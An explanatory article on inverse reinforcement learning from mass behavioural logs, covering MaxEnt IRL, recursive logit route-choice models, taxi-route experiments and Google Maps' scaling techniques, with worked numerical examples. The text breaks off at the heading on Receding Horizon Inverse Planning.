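# Learning rewards from mass behavioural logs for navigation and recommendation systems

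## What does it mean to learn a reward from recorded behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a reward function, a numerical score that would explain people's choices, from records of what they did. Companies that run navigation apps and recommendation feeds have enormous numbers of these records, and they can use a learned reward to decide which roads or items to offer people next. The methods developed separately in control engineering, economics and machine learning. They all assume that people make, at least roughly, the choices that would earn a high score.

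A road in Nottingham, England, illustrates the problem. Google's map data listed it as private property because of a large gate, so Google Maps sent drivers a longer way. Drivers kept using the road without trouble because the gate is almost never closed. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) presents this as a success for IRL, which raised the road's score until the app recommended it. But the trips alone could be explained in several ways. The map might be wrong, local drivers might like the road enough to risk finding the gate shut, or they might be trespassing.

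A *behavioural log* is the stored record of what users did in a service, in this case the routes they drove with navigation switched on. One driven route is a *demonstration*. To learn from demonstrations, an analyst needs a formal description of the decisions behind them. The standard one is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), made up of states, actions, transitions between states, and rewards. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) treats each road segment as a state and each turn onto another segment as an action. The *reward function* gives every turn a number, zero or below, and a route's total reward is the sum of these numbers up to the destination. A higher total means a better route. A *policy* is a rule that gives the turn to take from each segment, or the probability of each possible turn.

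The *choice model* is the assumption that links rewards to behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gated road costs a driver 4 points for time and the app adds a penalty of 10 for private property, while the detour costs 9. If drivers always took the route with the highest total, nobody would use the gated road. The usual choice model in this field, the logit, is softer. Here it makes each route's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

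P(gated road) = e^(−14) / (e^(−14) + e^(−9)) ≈ 0.007

The app's scores imply that about 7 drivers in 1,000 go through the gate. Suppose that 80 in 100 do. Under the logit, the gap between the two rewards equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If the detour stays at −9, the gated road must score about −7.6, so the penalty must fall from 10 to 3.6.

A choice model without randomness could not have produced that figure or explained the 20 drivers who took the detour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this problem as statistical degeneracy. People in the same observed state do different things, which cannot happen in a model where everyone takes the single best action. Economists usually attribute the variation to things the driver knows and the analyst doesn't. Machine-learning researchers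 more often assume a policy that is random by design. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the standard versions of these two accounts imply the same choice probabilities, so researchers could not distinguish them with any amount of logged behaviour.

### The inverse problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and looks for a policy. Chess is the easy case, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and a program that plays against itself many times can find a very strong policy from those three numbers. In general the aim is to maximise the expected value of

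r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and β is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Barnes and colleagues drop the discount for road trips, since a trip ends.

In IRL, the analyst has a set of demonstrations and knows everything about the MDP except the reward. The task is to find a reward function that, together with the choice model, accounts for the demonstrations. Kang points out that each entry in the data holds a state, an action and the next state, but never a reward.

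The inverse problem is worth solving because rewards outside games are often hard to write down. Rawat and Rust borrow the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Google faced the same difficulty in routing. The baseline for its IRL experiments was predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, so someone had to decide how many minutes to add for a U-turn.

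A more direct way to use a log is to copy the policy. *Imitation learning*, in its simplest form, treats each recorded decision as a labelled example and trains a model to predict the action from the state. It needs no reward and no theory of why people act as they do, but the model has little information about unfamiliar places. As Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) explain in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, one wrong prediction can put the model in a state that the training data never covered, where its next predictions get worse.

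The difference matters most when conditions change. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics, where the same distinction exists between models that summarise behaviour and models that infer the preferences behind it. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour contains almost no direct evidence of what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what car owners want, then computed how people with those preferences would buy and trade cars under other tax rates. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These results depend on the inferred preferences being right and staying the same when the tax changes.

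The two approaches can also be combined. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used IRL to find a good policy. They showed that the resulting policy's performance is close to the expert's when measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

### Why a company would want the reward

For a navigation service, the strongest argument for learning a reward rather than copying a policy is that the same reward works for every destination. A driver at a given junction should turn left for the airport and right for the hospital, so a copied policy has to cover every combination of place and destination. With a reward, the penalty for a rough road is the same wherever the driver is going, and only the end point changes. Barnes and colleagues point out that, with S states and A actions, a table of rewards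 needs on the order of S × A entries, while a table of policies for all destinations needs S² × A. Their road network has 200 million states, so the table of policies would be 200 million times larger.

It also reduces the computation needed to answer each request. Google can compute the reward of every segment once, store the results, and answer each request with a fast search for the highest-reward path. A learned policy would have to run again for every request and at every step of the route.

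An operator can also inspect a learned reward. Barnes recommends looking at road segments where the learned reward differs widely from the old hand-tuned one, and gives the Nottingham gate as an example of what this comparison can reveal. In a copied policy, the same error would be spread over all the turns that lead towards or away from the gate. Because rewards add up along a route, an operator can also add its own terms to the learned ones, for emissions or safety, and search for the best route under the sum.

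Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published algorithms for IRL in 2000, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). But Tran and colleagues argue that a reward transfers to a new setting only if it captures a stable preference, and that a reward learned from trips may instead reflect local congestion, sensor faults or the habits of the people who happen to use the app. Google's results partly support this, since the reward models it trained for separate regions did worse on roads outside their own region. Applying a reward to a new destination in the same city is a much smaller step than applying it in a new country.

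### Implicit and explicit feedback

Trips, clicks and minutes watched are *implicit* feedback, traces that people leave while doing something else. *Explicit* feedback is an answer to a question about what someone thinks or wants, such as a star rating or a survey response.

Tran and colleagues compare household surveys with GPS traces in travel research. A survey can record why someone made a trip, which vehicles the household had and whether a child had to be at school by a fixed time, but it may cover only a day or two. GPS traces record the same people's movements repeatedly and in fine detail, but they have gaps and contain very little information about the purpose of trips.

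Services use implicit feedback mostly because it is abundant and requires no effort from users. Google's training run used 110 million demonstrations from a two-week sample of trips. No survey collects nearly that much data, and few drivers would agree to rate every junction. Barnes writes that travel patterns are often "the most natural visibility we have" into travellers' preferences, which is fair as a description of what a map company can see.

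The logs are less complete than their size suggests. Google used only trips that people made in active navigation mode, and it removed routes with loops, poor GPS quality or unusual length. These filters are a sensible way to reduce noise, but they would also remove a Sunday drive that someone made in a circle for the view, which is better evidence of how much people value scenery than many commutes are.

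### Where the idea came from

Barnes and colleagues trace IRL to the engineer Rudolf Kálmán, who in 1964 studied how to find the criteria by which a given rule for controlling a system is the best one. He called this the inverse problem of optimal control. He may not have been first, since Kalaba and Bellman had already taken up an inverse problem in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control* (1963).

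Control engineers had a practical reason to study the inverse problem. They could compute the best controller once someone had defined "best", but designers often settled on a definition by trying one criterion after another until the result looked good. Obermayer and Muckler (1965) criticised this practice in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, and then asked what a human operator is optimising, if the operator performs optimally. Their data were inconclusive. They also saw that any control system, even an unstable one, counts as optimal if the criterion can be chosen freely. This was an early recognition that many different rewards can fit the same behaviour.

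Economists came to this problem by studying bus maintenance. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. According to teaching notes by the economist Fedor Iskhakov, each bus came in once a month, and Zurcher either did ordinary maintenance or replaced the engine. Replacement costs money now and saves trouble later, so a single month's decision makes sense only as part of a long plan. Rust's method, the nested fixed point algorithm, tries different values for the unknown quantities in the reward, solves the whole planning problem for each trial, and chooses the values that make the recorded decisions most probable. Economists call this approach structural estimation. Its main computational burden is solving a full decision problem at every trial, which also made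 IRL hard to apply to the world's roads.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derived three algorithms for IRL and proposed using it either to teach a machine a skill from demonstrations or to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. An engineer who wants a helicopter to fly well can accept any reward that leads to good flying, but a biologist who wants to know what an animal is after needs the one the animal is actually optimising. A company that learns a reward from its users' trips need only meet the engineer's standard if it claims just to predict routes, but it must meet the biologist's if it claims to have learned what travellers prefer.

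### Reward, policy and preference

The reward that predicts people's behaviour, the policy that a company deploys and people's own preferences can differ even in simple cases, though they are easy to confuse.

A learned reward is whatever set of numbers makes the logged choices probable under the choice model. In Nottingham, the number for one road went up because the map data were wrong about a gate, so the increase need not reflect anyone's preference for that road. Tran and colleagues describe a similar case in which a commuter avoids a toll road. The toll may be too high for her, or she may have a school deadline, no access to a suitable vehicle, or poor information about the route. She may also be avoiding other people's traffic, or the GPS record may have a gap. A flexible enough reward model can give the road the same score whichever of these six explanations is true.

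The deployed policy is what the service does with the learned reward. While fitting the reward, Google's researchers treat drivers as choosing partly at random. When someone asks for directions, the system returns the single path with the highest reward. So the policy used to model drivers differs from the one used to guide them, even though both share a reward, and the difference grows if the company adds its own aims. For this reason, Tran and colleagues want to keep traveller preferences, the operator's objective and people's willingness to accept a recommendation separate.

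Preferences are what a person cares about in a route or an evening's viewing, whether or not any logged choice expresses it. If a driver would love a quiet back road but has never heard of it, the log won't show that preference. Barnes and colleagues concede that, even though they filter out poor routes, their policy "will inadvertently learn some rewards which do not reflect users' true latent preferences". They attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, which suggests that cleaner data would help. For the toll road, cleaner data would close the gap in the GPS record but would not rule out the other five explanations.

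## How is a reward computed from the routes people drove?

Suppose that drivers on two different trips each choose between a toll road and a free one, and care only about time and the toll. On trip A, the toll road saves 4 minutes, and 40 of 100 drivers take it. On trip B, it saves 8 minutes for the same toll, and 65 of 100 take it. An analyst wants to use these invented counts to estimate t, the penalty for each minute of driving, and w, the penalty for paying the toll.

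On trip A, the free road's reward exceeds the toll road's by w − 4t. Under the logit choice model, that gap equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares of drivers. The same reasoning applies to trip B, which gives two equations:

w − 4t = ln(60/40) ≈ 0.405

w − 8t = ln(35/65) ≈ −0.619

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 4t ≈ 1.025, so t is about 0.256 and w about 1.43. The toll therefore lowers the reward as much as 5.6 minutes of driving. The analyst can now predict choices on a trip that isn't in the data. If the toll road saved 6 minutes, its reward would be about 0.11 higher, and about 53 drivers in 100 would take it.

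Trip A alone is not enough to determine t and w. Its 40–60 split fits t = 0.1 and w = 0.805, which makes the toll equivalent to about 8 minutes, but it fits t = 1 and w = 4.405 equally well, which makes the toll equivalent to only 4.4 minutes. For the trip that saves 6 minutes, the first pair predicts 45 toll users in 100 and the second predicts 83. Adding trip B makes it possible to determine both values because the time saved changes while the toll stays the same. If trip B had also saved 4 minutes, data from a million more drivers would not have separated t from w.

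### From two roads to a network

Real data contain far more trips than unknown weights, and no weights fit every trip exactly. The analyst therefore looks for the weights that make the full set of recorded routes most probable. On real trips, drivers also choose among many more than two routes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) presents a method for handling that many routes, called MaxEnt, which much later work builds on.

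Each route ζ has a list of feature counts, f(ζ), such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. The route's total reward, θ·f(ζ), is the sum of each count multiplied by its weight in θ. In the toll example, the features are minutes and tolls, and their weights are −t and −w.

Their derivation starts from Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching average feature counts. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, then any behaviour with the same average counts as the demonstrations earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. But many probability distributions over routes have the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. This distribution favours no route more than the averages require. In symbols, they maximise

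−Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ)

subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) matching the observed averages and the probabilities adding up to 1. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint, θ to the first and λ to the second, and sets the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

−ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ = 0

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all routes. This is the logit again. The reward weights came in as multipliers that enforce the constraints, so the derivation needs no theory of what drivers want. Reading θ as drivers' tastes takes a further assumption.

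Z is hard to compute directly. The number of routes grows exponentially with their length, and it is infinite if drivers can go round in circles. The solution is to work backwards from the destination, one road segment at a time. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking turn a from segment s, and s′ the segment it leads to. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over the turns a

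π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

with V = 0 at the destination. Q is the value of a turn, counting both its own reward and the value of the place it leads to. V combines the values of all the turns available at s. If one turn is worth −10 and another −15, V is −9.99, almost the same as the better turn. If both are worth −10, V is −9.3, because having two good options counts for something. Researchers call this a soft maximum, and the recursion the soft Bellman equation. With an ordinary maximum in its place, the same recursion would find the single best route.

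The policy π gives the probability of each turn. Tran and colleagues show that multiplying these probabilities along a route cancels the intermediate values of V and leaves the exponential of the route's total reward minus V at the origin. Since V at the origin equals ln Z, the result is exactly the formula for whole routes. The analyst can therefore compute the probability of any route without listing the alternatives.

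### One training step

To improve the weights, the analyst needs to know how the probability of the recorded routes changes with each weight. For MaxEnt, the gradient of the average log-probability is the average observed feature counts minus the expected counts under the model.

In the toll example, the weights start at t = 0 and w = 0, and the model predicts that half the drivers on each trip will take the toll road, paying 100 tolls and saving 600 minutes in total. The drivers in the data paid 105 tolls and saved 680 minutes. They saved more time than predicted, so t has to rise. They also paid five more tolls than predicted, so w at first moves the wrong way and falls below zero. With a step size of 0.0005, t becomes 0.04 and w becomes −0.0025. The model now predicts 112 tolls, which is more than the drivers paid, so w starts to rise on the next step. Further steps bring t to 0.256 and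 w to 1.43. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the problem is convex when each turn always leads to the same place, as on a road network, so the search cannot get stuck at a false optimum.

On a real network, the computer begins each training step with a *backward pass*. It sets V to 0 at the destination and to minus infinity everywhere else, then applies the recursion repeatedly. After n rounds, V covers every route of up to n turns. The final values give the probability of each turn.

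The *forward pass* starts with one imaginary driver at the origin of a recorded trip. The computer divides this driver among the possible turns according to their probabilities, divides the fractions again at the next junction, and continues until almost all of the driver has reached the destination. If 0.3 of a driver uses a road, the model predicts that 3 in 10 drivers will use it. Multiplying each segment's features by its expected visits and adding up the results gives the expected counts.

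The algorithm then updates the weights. If the recorded driver made 2 left turns and the forward pass expected 3.4, the weight on left turns goes down by 1.4 times the step size, so the penalty for a left turn grows. A neural network can replace the weighted sum. In that case, as *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* explains, the algorithm computes the gap between actual and expected visits for each turn and uses it to adjust the network's parameters.

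The computer has to repeat both passes for every destination, and again after every change to the weights. Rust's method for bus engines had the same drawback.

### Other assumptions about how drivers choose

Nathan Ratliff and colleagues had proposed a different method, *maximum margin planning*, in 2006 to teach robots to plan paths over rough ground. It treats each recorded route as the best one available. Many rewards could make a given route the best. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019) explain in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* that the method chooses the smallest weights that make the recorded route's reward higher than every alternative's by some margin.

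In the toll example, no weights can make both roads the best choice on trip A. Suppose the analyst keeps only the majority's choice on each trip. The free road must then score higher when the toll road saves 4 minutes and lower when the toll road saves 8, so the toll must be worth between 4 and 8 minutes. With a margin of 1 on each trip, the smallest weights are t = 0.5 and w = 3, which makes the toll worth 6 minutes. The answer would be the same for majorities of 51 in 100 or 99 in 100.

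Maximum margin planning is fast, since each training step needs only an ordinary search for the best path. But Ziebart and colleagues note that it has trouble when no single reward makes the recorded behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. This happens often, because people make mistakes and the model leaves out things they care about.

*Bayesian IRL*, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, allows for mistakes one turn at a time. The analyst starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and updates it with the data. The model scores each turn by its own reward plus the reward of the best route from there on, and the probability that a driver takes a turn rises exponentially with its score. The score therefore assumes that the driver makes no mistakes after that turn.

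Ziebart and colleagues compare MaxEnt with the Bayesian IRL model on a small example in which three routes from A to B have equal rewards. Route 3 separates from the others at the first junction, and routes 1 and 2 split later. MaxEnt gives each route a probability of one third. In the Bayesian model, the two turns at the first junction score the same, so route 3 gets a probability of one half and the others get one quarter each. This model gives different probabilities for the return trip from B to A, although the three routes are still equally good. It can also make the highest-reward route less likely than a worse one.

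Equal thirds can also be wrong. If routes 1 and 2 differ only by one side street, many drivers would think of them as the same route, and it would be more accurate to give that pair half and route 3 the other half. MaxEnt counts every variant as a full alternative, so it tends to predict too much traffic on corridors with many small variations.

The three methods differ in how many of a driver's upcoming turns they model as noisy choices. Maximum margin planning models none this way, Bayesian IRL only the next one, and MaxEnt every turn up to the destination. Google's algorithm, RHIP, lets the operator choose a number in between.

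### The same recursion in transport economics

Transport economists reached the same equations in a different way. They had long applied the logit model to lists of candidate routes. But Zimmermann and Frejinger explain that nobody can list every route through a real city, and that the data don't show which routes a driver considered. Estimates based on a partial list can be biased.

Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013), in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, avoided listing routes by modelling one road link at a time. In this model, now known as *recursive logit*, each possible next link has a utility that the analyst can model and a random shock that only the driver knows. The driver picks the link with the highest total of utility, shock and expected value of the rest of the trip. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a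 skewed bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values, the expected value of the best option is, apart from a constant, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is the V of the MaxEnt recursion. Fosgerau and colleagues showed that their model is equivalent to a logit over infinitely many routes, and applied it to a network with more than 7,000 links.

Mai and Jaillet (2020), in *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*, gave a general proof of the equivalence that Kang describes between hidden shocks and a policy that is random by design. The shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, and the policy is random because the decision-maker gets a bonus for varied choices, measured by entropy. Stefano Ermon and colleagues had already shown this for decisions with a fixed number of steps, in a 2015 study of herders' migrations in East Africa, and Mai and Jaillet extended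 it to decisions with no fixed end. They also show that the equivalence doesn't cover every kind of random shock, with a counterexample in which the shocks are not independent and identically distributed and no entropy bonus of this kind can reproduce it. Conversely, *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) shows that under certain conditions logit choices can come only from Gumbel shocks.

Tran and colleagues list the conditions under which recursive logit and MaxEnt give the same route probabilities. Each turn must lead to a known place, rewards must add up along the route without discounting, and the trip must end at the destination. The shocks must all have the same scale, and drivers must be certain to arrive eventually. The last condition matters if, for example, a junction has two loops that each bring the driver back with a reward of −0.5. There are then 2ⁿ ways to drive n laps, each with weight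 e^(−0.5n), so the total weight of n laps is about 1.21ⁿ. The sum over all n is infinite, so the formula gives no probabilities, even though every lap has a negative reward.

When these conditions hold, the remaining differences are mostly computational. The main one, according to *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is how each field approximates V. In recursive logit, the recursion is linear in exp(V), so a computer can solve for every segment at once as a system of linear equations instead of in repeated rounds.

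Transport economists have also done more to handle overlapping routes. These routes cause a problem because of a property of the logit called independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means the ratio between two routes' probabilities stays the same whatever other routes exist. Fosgerau and colleagues added a correction to the utility of links that many routes share. *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis* (Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger, 2015) relaxes the property itself by letting the size of the shocks vary from link to link, so the model no longer matches MaxEnt exactly.

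Even where the probabilities match, they may mean different things. Tran and colleagues warn that the randomness could reflect tastes the analyst can't see or people's limited precision, and that these interpretations lead to different predictions about what would happen after a change. Suppose 20 drivers in 100 take the slower of two roads. If they have good reasons that the data don't show, most of them should stay on it even after an app points out the faster road. If they are making a mistake, they should switch.

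### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested MaxEnt on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded by GPS over 12 weeks. The data covered more than 100,000 miles, and the road network had over 300,000 segments. They believed this was the largest IRL problem anyone had tackled, though Google's road network is several hundred times larger. They split the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips.

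The reward had 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and the kind of turn. To save time during training, the researchers compared each recorded route only with a set of reasonably good alternatives. They then gave each method the start and end of a test trip and measured how much of the driver's route it predicted.

| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
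|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Bayesian IRL choice model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| MaxEnt | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The choice model clearly made a difference, since the three learned methods ranged from 75.3% to 78.8%. MaxEnt's lead over the Bayesian IRL model was statistically significant but small. The two differed more in the probabilities they gave recorded routes, which were almost three times as high under MaxEnt on (geometric) average. These probabilities matter for questions such as how likely a driver is to use a particular street, which a method that outputs only one best route can't answer.

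The learned weights are also easy to interpret. Converted into time, they include a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which counts against routes with many short streets. The features described the roads but not the traffic on them, so if drivers avoided a main road because of its rush-hour jams, this would have appeared in the weights as a dislike of roads of that type.

### Rewards that depend on the trip

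In the Pittsburgh model, a mile of local road has the same reward on every trip. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) uses neural networks to let the reward depend on context, especially the destination. For example, a driver might be happy to use small streets near the end of a trip but not at the beginning.

An adversarial method learns the reward by training two neural networks against each other. The generator produces routes turn by turn, and the second network, which contains the reward, learns to distinguish generated turns from recorded ones. This training makes the generated routes more realistic and removes the need for a backward pass over the whole road network.

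The data came from 10,609 taxis in Shanghai over six days in April 2015. Zhao and Liang used trips with a passenger on board, within an area of 712 road links. They dropped trips of fewer than 15 links because drivers took the shortest path on about 80% of them, so there was little for a better model to improve. 24,470 trips remained. They scored each prediction by counting the links to insert, delete or replace to turn the predicted route into a recorded one (the edit distance), then dividing by the recorded route's length. If drivers had used several routes between the same two points, only the closest one counted. With 10,000 training trips, the average score was 0.228.

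The new model did better than recursive logit and two path-based logit models, even for destinations missing from the training data. Zhao and Liang also tested two imitation methods that copy a policy, using similar neural networks and the same inputs. Both beat the logit models too, and the reward-based model was only modestly ahead of the better of the two. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the networks and the richer inputs, though it isn't clear how much came from learning a reward. Learning a reward seems to have helped most with small samples. With 100 or 1,000 training trips and unfamiliar destinations, the simpler imitation method did much worse than the others.

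The most influential input was the shortest distance from the current link to the destination. When Zhao and Liang removed the inputs that described the destination, the edit distance rose to 0.829 and generated routes often looped. In MaxEnt, V captures the remaining distance and r describes only the road, but here the reward contains some of both. An operator could therefore no longer store one number for each turn and reuse it for every destination, although that reuse was the main attraction of learning a reward.

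Training was also slow. Training on 10,000 trips took about five hours, plus an hour to prepare the inputs, compared with four minutes for recursive logit. Once trained, the model was faster, generating the test routes in 1.5 seconds compared with 4.1 seconds for recursive logit.

### Training through a shortest-path solver

Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, return to the assumption that every driver takes the best path. They cite research in which only 40% to 60% of travellers took the fastest route, and they explain the other travellers' choices by giving every trip its own set of perceived costs. A neural network estimates these costs from the road network, current travel times, the trip's start and end, and the driver's past habits, such as how sharply they accelerate. A standard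 solver then finds the path with the lowest total cost. Training adjusts the neural network so that this path overlaps as much as possible with the one the driver took.

A small change in costs usually leaves the lowest-cost path unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the path switches. To get a usable gradient, Kim and colleagues run the solver twice with the same random noise, once with the current costs and once with costs shifted to reduce the mismatch. They use the difference between the two paths as an approximate gradient. This method is closely related to MaxEnt, whose gradient is also a difference between two sets of road visits, but it replaces the backward and forward passes with repeated searches for the lowest-cost path.

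Removing the noise from the choice model also means the data cannot determine the scale of the costs. In the toll example, doubling both t and w would change the predicted shares, because the logit's noise has a fixed size. If drivers always take the lowest-cost path, doubling every cost changes nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps perceived costs near observed travel times. In 1992, Burton and Toint had similarly looked for the solution closest to an existing estimate in problems such as inferring how fast seismic waves travel through rock.

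Kim and colleagues used 131,792 trips in three districts of Seoul and held back a fifth of them for testing. They measured the overlap between two routes as the number of links in both divided by the number in either. Their method scored 0.666, compared with 0.533 for the best path-based logit, 0.445 for an adversarial model based on Zhao and Liang's, and 0.422 for recursive logit. Without the penalty that sets the scale, their method's score fell to 0.505.

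Kim and colleagues scored the methods in different ways. For recursive logit and the adversarial model, they simulated 30 routes per trip and counted only the best match, so the new method's lead over those two is convincing. For the path-based logits, they averaged the scores of ten candidate routes, weighted by probability. The new method's lead over these logits is less certain, because a logit's single most probable route might well have scored higher than that average.

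The personal part of the model contributed little overall. Removing the information on driving habits lowered the score from 0.666 to 0.660. The drop was larger, from 0.835 to 0.801, on a subset of 3,668 trips between places where drivers used many different routes.

Kim and colleagues treat perceived travel times as an explanation of why drivers choose their routes. In one case, the fastest route took 11.5 minutes, but the driver chose one that took 13.6. The model put the perceived time at 25.9 minutes for the fastest route and 17.7 for the chosen one, and the researchers suggest that the driver was avoiding a motorway slip road that often jams. They may be right, but the method assumes that drivers always take the route with the shortest perceived time, so it has to explain any detour by a longer perceived time on the routes not taken. If the driver had gone that way to buy petrol, the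 model would still have assigned the faster route a longer perceived time.

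## How did Google Maps do this for the world's roads?

Google's researchers started from MaxEnt and rebuilt most of it to handle a network of 200 million road segments. They divided the world into regions, shrank the road graph, and replaced most of the noisy planning with ordinary shortest-path searches. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, gives the fullest description.

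### The map and the trips

For each connection between two road segments, the researchers had data such as the distance, speed limit, surface, road type, any change of road name, and a predicted travel time. The predicted time was based on past traffic because engineering constraints kept the team from using Google's live predictions. If a crash drove people off a motorway one afternoon, the model would have no information about the crash, and their detour would count in training as evidence against the motorway itself.

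A phone records a trip as a series of GPS points, which can be several metres off, so the raw record doesn't show for certain which roads the driver used. The team inferred the route with a *hidden Markov model*, which treats the true road segment at each moment as unknown and finds the sequence of connected segments that best explains the points. If two roads run side by side, a single point may fit both, but later points will usually fit only one.

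The researchers filtered the trips with guidance from several experts, each with at least five years' experience curating routing databases. They then split the two weeks of data by date into 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation. The average drive was 9.7 km long, took 13.3 minutes and crossed about 100 road segments. The dataset for mopeds and scooters was separate and much smaller, and its average trip was 3 km. Google offers two-wheeler navigation only in some regions, so the team trained a worldwide model only for driving.

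### Why plain MaxEnt breaks down

MaxEnt's repeated planning becomes very slow at this size. Each round of the backward pass carries information only one turn further from the destination, so the pass needs at least as many rounds as there are turns between the most distant segment and the destination. On a worldwide graph, even the descriptions of the roads do not fit in the fast memory of the training processors.

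MaxEnt can also fail outright on a whole network, as it did at the junction with two loops, if the routes' weights add up to infinity. Each extra turn increases the number of possible routes and reduces the weight of each one. If the number grows faster than the weights shrink, ever longer routes take up all the probability. The imaginary driver in the forward pass then drives around forever, and the recorded routes have a probability of zero, so the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, is infinite.

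The dominant eigenvalue, λ, of a table of turns determines which of the two outweighs the other. The table has a row for the segment each turn leaves and a column for the segment it enters, and the entry for each turn is e^(reward). The destination is omitted. The nth power of this table gives the total weight of all n-turn routes between each pair of segments. Once n is large, each further turn multiplies these totals by roughly λ. For the two loops, which each had a reward of −0.5, λ is 2e^(−0.5), or about 1.21.

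Barnes and colleagues prove that the loss is finite if λ is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1. They leave open the case where λ equals 1. Brian Ziebart briefly noted the condition in 2010. In the example, λ drops below 1 if the penalty for each lap is more than ln 2, about 0.69.

Computing λ for a large network takes a lot of computation, but adding up each row of the table is a quick way to rule out an infinite loss. λ can never exceed the largest row total, so the loss is finite if every row adds up to less than 1. A segment with three exits meets this condition if the reward for each exit is below −ln 3, about −1.1. A network can fail this test and still have a finite loss, since a few turns with rewards near zero do no harm when the turns around them have much lower rewards.

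The team ran into the problem during training. MaxEnt's loss jumped when rewards came close to zero, where extra turns carry almost no penalty. The team controlled this by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules.

### Making each update cheaper

The researchers gave each region of the world its own reward model, called an expert, and assigned every trip to exactly one expert. This allows the experts to train at the same time on different machines. Barnes explains on Google's research blog that the regions cannot be smaller than a metropolitan area, because training has to consider all reasonable routes between a trip's start and end.

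This division prevents the experts from learning from one another, so if trips in one region show how much drivers dislike unpaved roads, the expert for a region with few trips doesn't benefit. The researchers considered adding parameters shared by all regions, but they expected little gain because they had so many trips and accuracy hardly varied with the size of a region. Smaller regions did train faster, so a more even division would have made better use of the machines.

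They also made the graph smaller. The program stores it as a table with one row per segment and enough columns for the segment with the most exits. Most segments have fewer exits, so much of the table is padding. *Splitting* replaces a segment with many exits with several linked segments that have fewer, which adds a few rows but makes the table narrower. *Merging* combines a segment that has only one exit with the segment it leads to, since the driver has nothing to decide there.

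In the test cities, the two changes together cut the rows from about 124,000 to 85,000 and the columns from an average of 4.9 to 3. Training ran 2.7 times faster, mostly because of merging, and accuracy stayed the same. Merging adds the features of the two segments, which is exact if the reward is a weighted sum of features but only approximate if it is a neural network. The team also tried a format without any padding, but it was 50 times slower in Bekasi, Indonesia.

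Another improvement, *MaxEnt++*, first runs a shortest-path search, then starts the backward pass with V set to the total reward of the best route from each segment, instead of minus infinity as in ordinary MaxEnt. In the earlier example of two options worth −10 each, V would start at −10, close to the correct −9.3. This made training 16% faster than ordinary MaxEnt with no loss of accuracy.

The backward pass is equivalent to power iteration, a simple method for finding a matrix's dominant eigenvector, so the researchers also tried Arnoldi iteration, a more sophisticated standard method. It failed on a synthetic grid of streets. The eigenvector's entries are e^V, which shrink exponentially with distance from the destination. If two turns lead to places where V is −20 and −21, the entries are about 2.1 and 0.8 billionths, and the policy depends on their ratio. An error of 10 billionths is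 negligible next to the value of 1 at the destination, but it overwhelms both entries. Arnoldi iteration even produced negative entries, which have no logarithm. Power iteration avoids this problem because it can work with V directly.

A direct solver for the forward pass worked better, but only on graphs of up to about 10,000 nodes. On larger graphs, it was no faster than repeating the steps.

### Receding Horizon Inverse Planning

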